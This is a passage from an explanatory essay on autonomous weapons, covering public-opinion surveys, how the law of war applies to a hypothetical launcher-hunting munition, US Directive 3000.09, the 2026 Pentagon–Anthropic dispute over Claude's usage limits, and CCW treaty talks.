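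The experiment is good evidence that the campaign's name does not create the opposition. It is weaker evidence that films do not influence most people, because a reminder given a minute earlier adds little to decades of stories about murderous machines.

### Accuracy, blame and dignity

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, studied which objection to autonomous weapons matters most to people. In June 2022, they asked 999 Americans to read about a United Nations force planning to strike a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village, then choose between a drone whose human pilot would pick the target and one whose software would. Some also read how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents.

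| What participants read about mistakes | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Both drones equally likely to make them | About 13% |
| Piloted drone somewhat more likely | About 61% |
| Piloted drone much more likely | About 66% |

The study reports the first figure, and the others follow from its odds ratios. A modest advantage in accuracy turned a small minority into a majority. When given no accuracy figures, people assumed the machine was less accurate. A separate group of 300 estimated the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one.

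Accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because about 87 per cent still preferred the pilot when the risks were equal. But participants had to choose one drone or the other, so a faint preference for the pilot counted the same as a total refusal to accept a machine. The most committed objectors are probably among the roughly one-third who still chose the human pilot when the pilot was much more likely to kill civilians, though some of them may not have believed the stated risks.

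Accountability had little effect on whether people chose the autonomous drone. Participants who read that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths were no more willing to choose it than those who read only that the risks were equal. In another sample of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought legal accountability would be harder to establish with an autonomous drone, in line with Sparrow's worry about responsibility, but those who thought so were no less likely to choose it.

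The evidence on dignity is mixed. A month after the main experiment, 836 of the participants answered three questions about dignity, and those who cared more about it were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. Part of that link comes from the questions themselves, because one asked whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. In the sample of 1,037, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between the two kinds of death, although 41 per cent thought that being killed by a computer program was less ethical.

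Rosendorf and colleagues conclude that the public will support autonomous weapons if they prove more accurate than weapons with human operators. Their experiment supports that prediction only if the public also believes the weapons are more accurate. Participants were told the error rates as facts, whereas a real public would hear them from an army or a manufacturer and might not believe them.

*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, describes a later experiment that extended the work to Brazil, Germany and China as well as the United States. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk affected opinion similarly in all four countries, and it made no difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

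### Polls since the dispute with Anthropic

In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to allow the military broader use of Claude or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. By early March, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had sued.

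Several organisations commissioned polls within days. Morning Consult, a research company, surveyed 1,976 American adults on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79 per cent wanted a human to always make the final decision before lethal force is used, with Democrats and Republicans each at 81 per cent. On AI-controlled weapons, 21 per cent wanted the country to develop and deploy them, 49 per cent wanted it to research but not deploy them, and 13 per cent wanted it to do neither.

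Morning Consult also questioned 2,200 adults on 6–8 March for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 72 per cent supported requiring a human operator's approval before an AI-powered system could use lethal force, and 13 per cent opposed it.

Opinion about the dispute itself was much more partisan. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), a poll of 1,541 registered voters on 8–12 March, found that 47 per cent sided with Anthropic and 31 per cent with Hegseth. Democrats favoured Anthropic by 78 to 4 per cent, and Republicans favoured Hegseth by 62 to 14. The question was partly about whether a contractor may set terms for the government, so a Republican could want a human to approve every strike and still side with Hegseth.

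None of these polls can show whether the dispute changed anyone's mind about autonomous weapons, because none repeated a question asked before it began. In ITIF's poll, 56 per cent of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

### How far wording moves the answer

Americans answered all the questions in this table in 2025 or early 2026.

| Poll | What respondents judged | Favourable to autonomous weapons | Unfavourable |
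|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Developing them | 39% | 48% |
| Gallup | Developing them if other nations do so first | 53% | 32% |
| ITIF | Developing and deploying them | 21% | 62% |
| ARI | Ever letting them decide alone to take a life | 29% | 57% |
| ARI | Requiring a human to approve lethal force | 13% | 72% |

The favourable share ranges from 13 to 53 per cent, partly because developing a weapon really is different from using it. But ARI asked the same people two nearly opposite questions, and at least 16 per cent of them agreed that AI weapons should sometimes decide alone, yet did not oppose a rule that would prevent it. Some may have wanted a general rule with rare exceptions. Others may have misread the first question, which began "Do you believe" but offered answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

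Support for a treaty is higher than opposition to the weapons themselves. In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 Americans a briefing and arguments from both sides. Majorities found the arguments against a ban convincing, including the danger of giving enemies an advantage. Even so, 74 per cent then favoured working for a treaty with an agency to enforce it, down from 81 per cent in 2024, according to the Program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This does not necessarily conflict with Gallup's result, because a treaty would also bind rivals, and a person can want every country to give up these weapons without wanting their own to do so alone.

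Concrete examples can also increase approval. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) describes a survey in which 1,087 adults spoke their answers into a microphone in March and April. Respondents were mostly opposed to AI in war when asked about it after a description of Anthropic's refusal. Support was the most common view when they were asked about the military's use of AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran. The second question described the pace of targeting as impossible without AI and did not mention the girls' school in Minab, though some respondents brought it up.

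*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). In every country, they rated a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention as the least appropriate. But its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom (3.89). This suggests far more tolerance than the Ipsos result.

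The wording probably explains much of the gap. Jungherr's respondents judged a "defense system" that destroys "enemy units", while Ipsos asked about weapons that attack unspecified "targets". An average near 4 can also come from a population split between firm supporters and firm opponents.

Belief that AI benefits society best predicted support for all six uses together, followed by willingness to use military force. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to ratings of the six uses together, but it lowered ratings of the fully autonomous weapon. People who object to autonomous weapons on principle therefore don't necessarily object to software that analyses satellite images or suggests targets.

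### Soldiers and AI researchers

There is much less evidence about soldiers. *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) found that military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops were the most opposed. This is striking because these weapons are supposed to protect soldiers. But only about one American adult in 200 is on active duty, so a typical sample of 1,000 would include about five. The finding for the wider military community therefore deserves more weight than the one for active-duty troops.

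Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, has surveyed American officers and cadets about AI-enabled weapons. His work suggests that their trust in these weapons depends on factors such as what the weapon is for and how closely people supervise it. Soldiers' survey answers may also differ from how they act when operating a weapon. The West Point cadets who judged aircraft in Kahn's experiment were harder to mislead than civilians, but the experiment did not measure their views on whether such weapons should exist.

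*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, reports the main survey of AI researchers, covering 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents were overwhelmingly against researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but less opposed to other military work, especially on logistics. They answered in 2019, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the spread of large language models. Their expertise makes them better judges of how software fails than of what a commander may do with it, and academic authors may think differently from engineers who choose to work for arms companies.

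### The people nobody asked

Rosendorf's participants decided how to attack a village in Nigeria, but all of them were American. The whole field has the same imbalance. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that their nine countries do not include Ukraine, Russia, Israel, India or Turkey. Ipsos polled in all of these except Ukraine, but also had no sample in Libya, Iran or Gaza. Online panels also miss people without a reliable internet connection, and war increases their number.

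It is hard to guess what people in those places would say. A Ukrainian living near the front might welcome a drone that jamming cannot stop but dread the Russian V2U, which may choose its own targets. Someone in Gaza might care less about whether software or an officer selected a building than whether anyone had checked who was inside. Their answers would not necessarily settle the matter, but they know more about living under these weapons than a respondent in Sweden and face far more of the risk.

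### What a majority can prove

Polls are good evidence of what voters would tolerate and how a government might lose their support. They also bear on moral arguments that depend on public attitudes, such as Sparrow's claim about contempt. The Ipsos respondents who said machines should not be allowed to kill give that claim some support, but the 71 per cent of Americans who saw no difference in dignity are evidence against it.

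A majority cannot by itself make a weapon right or wrong. If it could, using the same drone in 2020 would have been wrong in Sweden and right in India. Many of the answers also depend on factual beliefs, especially that machines make more mistakes than people, and a moral conclusion based on a guess about error rates is only as reliable as the guess. Some people would keep a human pilot whatever the error rates. New test results cannot refute their view, but they still need an argument for it. Opponents of the weapons also cite polls as evidence of the "public conscience", a phrase from the law of war whose legal force is a separate question.

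## The law of war and American rules on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so states apply the general rules on attacks to them. The fullest version of these rules is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to verify the target, choose methods that spare civilians and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts these three rules in substance.

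### One attack, step by step

Suppose a lorry-mounted rocket launcher has been shelling a brigade from an industrial estate on the edge of a town. The enemy jams radio signals there, so the brigade's commander considers a loitering munition that can search without a radio link. It would look for that type of launcher between 5.00 and 5.20 in the morning and destroy one. Its warhead can kill anyone within 20 metres.

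The first rule is distinction. Before launch, the commander can decide that this type of launcher is a military target, because civilians don't own any, but can't know whether a particular shape in a yard is one. The software makes that identification, and it might also give a high score to a mobile crane with its boom folded. The law requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt, but gives no figure for how much doubt is too much. Whoever sets the software's threshold is therefore partly answering a legal question.

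To judge proportionality, the commander has to estimate how many civilians will be nearby. A circle with a radius of 20 metres covers about 1,260 square metres. The expected number of people inside it is 0.06 if 50 people per square kilometre are outdoors at five in the morning, and 6.3 if 5,000 per square kilometre are outdoors when the day shift arrives at eight. The treaty does not set a number of civilian deaths that destroying a rocket launcher would justify. A commander might reasonably accept a 6 per cent chance of killing a bystander to stop the shelling, but refuse to kill six people. The test is what a reasonable commander would have expected with the information available, so a bad result does not prove that the decision was unlawful.

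The early hour, the small area and the 20-minute limit are all precautions. The commander should also ask whether a smaller warhead would be enough, and how to warn civilians, if possible, without warning the launcher's crew.

The duty to call off an attack is harder to meet, because nobody can see the estate after launch. If groups of civilians arrive in the yard at random, once every m minutes on average, the chance that at least one has arrived t minutes after somebody last looked is

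P = 1 − e^(−t/m)

If a group arrives every ten minutes on average, the chance that at least one has arrived is 18 per cent after two minutes and 86 per cent after twenty. If a group arrives every ten hours, the chance after twenty minutes is about 3 per cent. A judgment made in advance can therefore stay sound much longer in a nearly empty place than in a busy one, where it can go out of date within minutes.

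Surrender is the hardest thing to judge in advance. Suppose the crew hear the munition, climb down and wave a white cloth. The protocol forbids attacks on people whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as having surrendered. A gunner 20 kilometres away could not have seen the cloth and would break no rule by firing. The munition has a camera pointed at the crew, but its model was trained to recognise only launchers. Lawyers can argue either that nobody recognised the surrender, or that an army that sends a camera should use what it records.

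| Question | What the commander can settle before launch | What may change before the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Is this type of object a military target? | Almost everything | Little, unless friendly troops capture the launcher |
| Is this object of that type? | The threshold and the known error rate | The software labels each object it finds |
| What is destroying it worth? | The likely military advantage | Another unit may destroy it, or a ceasefire may begin |
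| How many civilians are nearby? | An estimate for that place and hour | People may arrive |
| Has the crew surrendered? | Nothing | Everything |

### Whether the law needs a human at the last moment

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, military lawyers then at the US Naval War College, argued in 2013 that existing law is sufficient. They distinguished weapons that are unlawful in themselves from unlawful uses of lawful weapons. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can direct it at a specific target or control its effects, or if it causes needless suffering. A weapon that could not distinguish soldiers from civilians might still be lawful against tanks in an empty desert or warships on the high seas. Armed forces already estimate civilian harm with standard methods, and Schmitt and Thurnher thought that people could set conservative limits on that harm in advance. The law binds the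 people who plan and launch the attack, and they may not use the weapon in a place where they cannot reasonably expect its use to comply.

Human Rights Watch reached the opposite conclusion in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. In many wars fighters wear no uniform, so soldiers have to judge what people intend. The report imagines a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could understand the scene, but a machine might register two armed people and a third running towards it. The report also argues that proportionality requires a person to weigh each situation as it arises, because programmers could not foresee every case.

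Schmitt and Thurnher have the better reading of the text. The rules on precautions apply to those who plan or decide on an attack, and none requires a person to approve each target just before the strike. But this reading would still make it unlawful for a commander to send a munition to search a crowded town for an hour, because the commander could rarely know enough about who would be there.

Human Rights Watch's argument is strongest for weapons that attack people, because identifying a lawful target then depends heavily on behaviour, and much weaker for those that attack a launcher, which looks the same whatever its crew intends. Its factual claims also need retesting, because software interprets scenes far better than it did in 2012. Better software would not rebut the claim that a human must make the judgment, but the treaty does not state that requirement, so supporters of the requirement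 need either a moral argument or a new rule.

If the commander sends 50 munitions to 50 similar estates, each with an expected 0.06 civilian deaths, the operation would be expected to kill about three civilians. The protocol doesn't make clear whether one approval for all 50 counts as one attack or many. The more launches a single decision covers, the less likely it is that anyone has considered each place.

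### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state makes this determination itself and does not have to disclose it. Few states are known to carry out such reviews systematically.

The United States is not bound by Article 36, but it has reviewed its weapons under its own rules since the 1970s. The Department of Defense requires lawyers to check that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons are consistent with all applicable law, particularly the law of war. Weapons that need senior officials' approval get a preliminary legal review before development and a completed one before fielding.

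A reviewer can easily establish that a bullet is lawful, because it behaves much the same everywhere. Whether the launcher-hunting munition is lawful depends on how often it mistakes cranes for launchers in different weather and with different numbers of cranes nearby. Lawyers can get those figures only from testers. A useful review would therefore approve the munition for stated conditions, such as sparsely populated areas in clear weather, and reviewers would have to repeat it after engineers retrained the model. The commander would still have a duty to judge each attack.

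Reviews may also miss software that only proposes targets. The American directive on autonomous weapons expressly excludes systems that are not weapon systems.

### The Martens clause

Opponents of autonomous weapons who cite opinion polls often appeal to the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899. In the protocol's version, people whom no treaty protects are still protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch argues that weapons that decide to kill without human compassion offend both humanity and public conscience, and that states should ban them.

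Schmitt has replied that the Martens Clause fills gaps where no treaty applies, and that the existing rules on attacks already cover these weapons. The International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons offers some support to each side. The court called the clause an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but could not conclude that using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in every circumstance.

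If the clause did not clearly outlaw nuclear weapons, it is unlikely to outlaw a drone that hunts rocket launchers. It also does not explain how to find out what the public conscience dictates. The polls are a poor guide because their results depend heavily on the question asked. The clause is more useful as an argument for negotiating a new rule than as proof that one already exists.

### How the American directive works

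The United States has the most detailed public procedure for deciding which autonomous weapons to build, Directive 3000.09. If the US Army wanted the launcher-hunting munition, it would go through these steps:

1. The Army classifies the munition as autonomous, because it would choose among launchers that no operator has selected.
2. The Army checks whether an exemption applies. None does, because the munition goes out to attack.
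3. Three officials decide whether formal development may begin: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design will keep the munition within the intended time and area and takes account of the risk to anything that is not a target.
4. Testers try the munition in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. They look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly.
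5. Before fielding, a second panel reviews the results. The under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. This panel wants evidence that operators understand the munition and that somebody will monitor it for new problems.
6. If engineers later make substantial changes to the algorithms, or the Army wants to use the munition against different targets or in a different environment, both reviews start again.

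The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need", but the general duties to test the weapon and review its legality would remain. A law passed for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any such waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for officials to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which leaves them to decide how many mistaken strikes a useful weapon may cause. This flexibility is sensible because a gun that protects a ship's crew and a drone that searches a town should not have to meet the same standard. But without a published figure, outsiders can't tell whether officials have been strict.

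The exemptions remove the senior review for supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or very large attacks, provided that the targets are equipment ("materiel" in military language). The directive does not name Aegis, but the system's Auto-Special mode fits this description when a captain uses it against incoming missiles, as does a Patriot battery guarding an airfield. Because the armed forces count aircraft as materiel, the exemptions probably also cover supervised fire at crewed aircraft.

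There are good reasons to exempt these systems from review by the most senior officials. A crew may have only seconds to react, and the armed forces have decades of experience with such systems. The exempt systems must still go through testing and legal review, and the Pentagon has to document why they qualify. But the exemption covers the class of automatic weapon with the best-documented record of killing friendly pilots, including in the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

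### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban these weapons or require a human in the loop. A 2018 American government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, says the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. People must take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they need not control it manually. The commander who chose the estate, the hour and the type of launcher could meet that standard without approving the strike itself.

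Officials sometimes describe the American rule as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may describe American practice, but the directive expressly provides for weapons that select targets without further intervention by an operator.

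Just Security suggests that, on a natural reading, the directive does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon. This is right in that the directive approves no particular weapon, but three officials could approve a fully autonomous one at any time under its current text. Just Security also notes that nobody has reported the United States fielding such a weapon, and that the Pentagon has not directly denied fielding one.

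### The procedure's record

There is little public evidence of how well the reviews work. Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the Pentagon had triggered the full review before the 2023 revision. The prospect of a review may have discouraged risky projects, or the armed forces may have proposed nothing outside the exemptions. After the revision, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on reviews of particular weapons.

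Congress now receives more information than the public does. The Pentagon must send the congressional defence committees a report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

The offices that carry out the rules are short of people and money. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI. The Pentagon office had filled three of its ten posts by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Some weapons and other AI projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The audited projects included software for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage.

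Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would also cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds. That office sets the standards for the realistic tests on which the reviews depend. None of this shows that a dangerous weapon has been approved, but the review procedure, however demanding, cannot protect anyone without enough people to carry it out.

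### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The order conflicted with Anthropic's ban on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new wording, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from a later court opinion. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

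The wording matters because the directive is a policy, not a law. The Pentagon has to follow it while it stands, but the defense secretary can change it without asking Congress. A contract that allows any lawful use would then allow whatever the new policy allowed, within the law of war and American statutes, neither of which bans autonomous weapons. Anthropic's clause would have stayed the same even if the Pentagon revised its rules.

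The Pentagon worried about relying on a supplier that might impose further limits. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told judges in May there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a government that did not trust the model could stop buying it, and that Congress had told agencies to consider such milder measures first.

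Both concerns are reasonable. An army needs to know that its software will work during a war, and a company may decline to sell a product for a use it thinks wrong. Ending the contract would have largely met both concerns. The courts therefore had to decide whether the Pentagon could also stop its other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

The courts have ruled differently because the Pentagon relied on two separate laws to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the designation made under one of them. She found evidence that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. She also held that the Pentagon had not shown that Anthropic's insistence on limits might lead to sabotage. In August,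 a San Francisco judge found the same designation unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, reasoning that the harm to Anthropic was financial and fairly contained, while the government was securing technology during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national-security risk. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the company was considering a further appeal. CCIA, a technology industry association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts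 as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

Neither court had to decide whether autonomous weapons are lawful or whether Claude could safely run one. The cases may have little direct effect on such weapons, since a weapon's own software is usually much narrower than a language model. Their larger effect is on who sets the limits, because if suppliers cannot add their own, any restriction beyond existing law has to come from the Pentagon or Congress.

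### The rewrite ordered in June

The presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, turned the Pentagon's position in the dispute into general policy. It ordered agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

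The memorandum also required the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. It gave little guidance on what to change. The new version must respect the chain of command and fit a policy that calls both for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for AI that is reliable and controllable. An official could cite rapid deployment as a reason to shorten the senior reviews, or reliability and control as reasons to strengthen the tests.

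Outside readers disagree about how to interpret the memorandum. The privacy group EPIC describes it as a removal of safeguards in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, sees it as an attempt to manage the government's dependence on technology that private companies own, not as deregulation.

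A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, asked Hegseth how a hurried rewrite would prevent friendly fire. Gallego (2026) also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing people in an allied country, so that the ally would restrict American bases or flights. He wanted answers by 26 June but had received none when NOTUS interviewed him.

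The Pentagon does not appear to have issued the rewrite. By early December, three months after the deadline, it had published no new version, and no news organisation seems to have reported one. Officials could have finished the rewrite without releasing it, but the law requires the secretary to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain why.

### What Congress has proposed

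In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defense bill. According to Liang, the draft would write the existing review process into law, so that a defense secretary could no longer abolish it alone. It would also require records of how a weapon selected its targets, and a central store of reports on failures and near misses. Accident inquiries rarely capture near misses, so such records could eventually help testers estimate real error rates. A separate provision would forbid using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

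The draft is less clear about weapons that work without a radio link. It would require operators to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. A strict reading would rule out the launcher-hunting munition and anything like the Harpy. Yet the same committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Congress would have to specify whether a time limit set before launch counts as a way of stopping the weapon.

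The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, requiring it to update its directive after considering many of the same issues. Congress had not completed the defence bill by early December. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the rewrite because he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress could usefully put into law that humans make the decision to use force.

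### The Autonomous Warfare Command

While the rewrite is overdue, the Pentagon is moving quickly to organise its forces around these weapons. Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would put the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. According to the memo Vincent obtained, the Pentagon intends to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but the memo says the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

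The plan would link soldiers directly with engineers and entrepreneurs so that they can modify equipment quickly as a war changes. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth wants to move decisions and money closer to front-line units. Ukraine's experience supports this approach, since a drone that cannot adapt to new jamming soon becomes useless.

Frequent model updates will be hard to reconcile with the directive as it stands. Suppose a unit retrains its munition's model every two weeks to keep up with enemy camouflage. Somebody has to decide whether each update differs "substantially" from the version that officials approved. A substantial change would require two more senior reviews, which would probably take far longer than two weeks. But 25 smaller changes in a year, none of them substantial alone, could produce a weapon that nobody has reviewed.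 The rewritten directive could set limits on error rates and target types for every update. Each version would be tested automatically before release, and any that failed would get a full review.

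## Treaty talks on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's directive binds only the United States, and a defense secretary can rewrite it, whereas a treaty would bind every state that joined. Governments have discussed one in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The CCW's 128 parties, among them the United States, Russia and China, decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal.

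### From informal talks to an agreed text

The parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings of experts, which took place in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The 2016 Review Conference replaced these meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 nonbinding guiding principles, including that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them.

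In 2023 the parties gave the group its first three-year mandate, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft and revised it during the talks. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this draft. By August 2026 the number had passed 70, according to the coalition's *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026).

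The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In den Bosch summarised the report for diplomats preparing the Review Conference, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report contains a working definition of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures on accountability and on reducing risk throughout a weapon's life. The American delegate particularly praised the definition and the paragraphs on human judgement. Russia also welcomed the report but said that each state should choose its own forms of human control, so the consensus is mostly on the term "control" and not on what it requires.

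Several states regretted what the group had left out. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Panama said practical guidance on how people should exercise control was missing. France and the United States said the group still had to settle when a modified weapon needs a new legal review.

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so votes there look much more decisive. In its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, 156 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025 and 163 did so in 2026. But voting for such a resolution does not commit a state to signing a treaty, and the 2025 text only called on the CCW's parties to finish the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation".

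### Banning some weapons and restricting the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want two tiers of rules, one prohibiting the most dangerous autonomous weapons and one limiting how armies may use the others. The most detailed version comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC says it does not want to ban all autonomous weapons.

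The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) proposes two prohibitions:

- weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain
- weapons that people design or use to target human beings directly

Every other autonomous weapon could attack only "military objectives by nature", things that are military in themselves, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. A bus that soldiers borrow for a day would not qualify, since it may be carrying civilians again when the weapon finds it. The user would also have to limit the area, duration and number of attacks, and keep the weapon away from places with civilians. Where feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Otherwise it would need a way to destroy or disable itself.

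| Proposed rule | Aegis in Auto-Special, set to fire at missiles | Drone with terminal guidance | Munition that searches an area for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the treaty cover it? | Yes | No, because a person chose the target | Yes |
| Are its effects predictable? | Mostly, since it follows written rules | – | Doubtful |
| Does it target people? | No | – | Yes |
| Are its targets military by nature? | Yes | – | – |
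| Are place and time limited? | Yes, if the captain sets limits | – | – |
| Are civilians absent? | In open ocean, but not near shipping lanes | – | – |
| Can a person stop it? | Yes | – | – |
| Result | Allowed within limits | Outside the treaty | Prohibited |

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked the group to ban autonomous weapons that attack people and to limit targets to objectives that are military by nature. The draft that the group took into its last session contained no such ban, and negotiators had removed an earlier limit on targets. The ban would apply even in a desert where the only people were enemy soldiers. This goes beyond existing law, which lets armies attack enemy soldiers unless they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC argues that a weapon working from a stored profile could hardly ever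 respect those exceptions. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons.

A strict reading of the proposal would forbid Aegis's Auto-Special mode when a merchant ship is a few miles from a destroyer in the Red Sea, because the ship is a civilian object. Crews may need the mode in such places, so negotiators would probably have to write an exception for defence against incoming missiles, or define the relevant place as the low, narrow band of air where the captain's rule allows automatic fire. The restriction makes much more sense for automatic fire at crewed aircraft, where an airliner over the Gulf would be a reason to turn the automatic mode off.

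The ICRC's proposed limits would also be stricter than the ordinary rule of proportionality. Under that rule, the commander who wanted to send a munition after a rocket launcher on an industrial estate could lawfully accept a 6 per cent chance of killing a bystander. The proposal would prohibit sending it unless the estate was free of civilians.

These rules do not cover terminal guidance, because the ICRC does not consider a drone to be selecting a target autonomously when it locks on to one that a person has already chosen. This exclusion applies only while the drone stays with that target. Software that loses a lorry behind a building and may pick the next one it sees is selecting a target.

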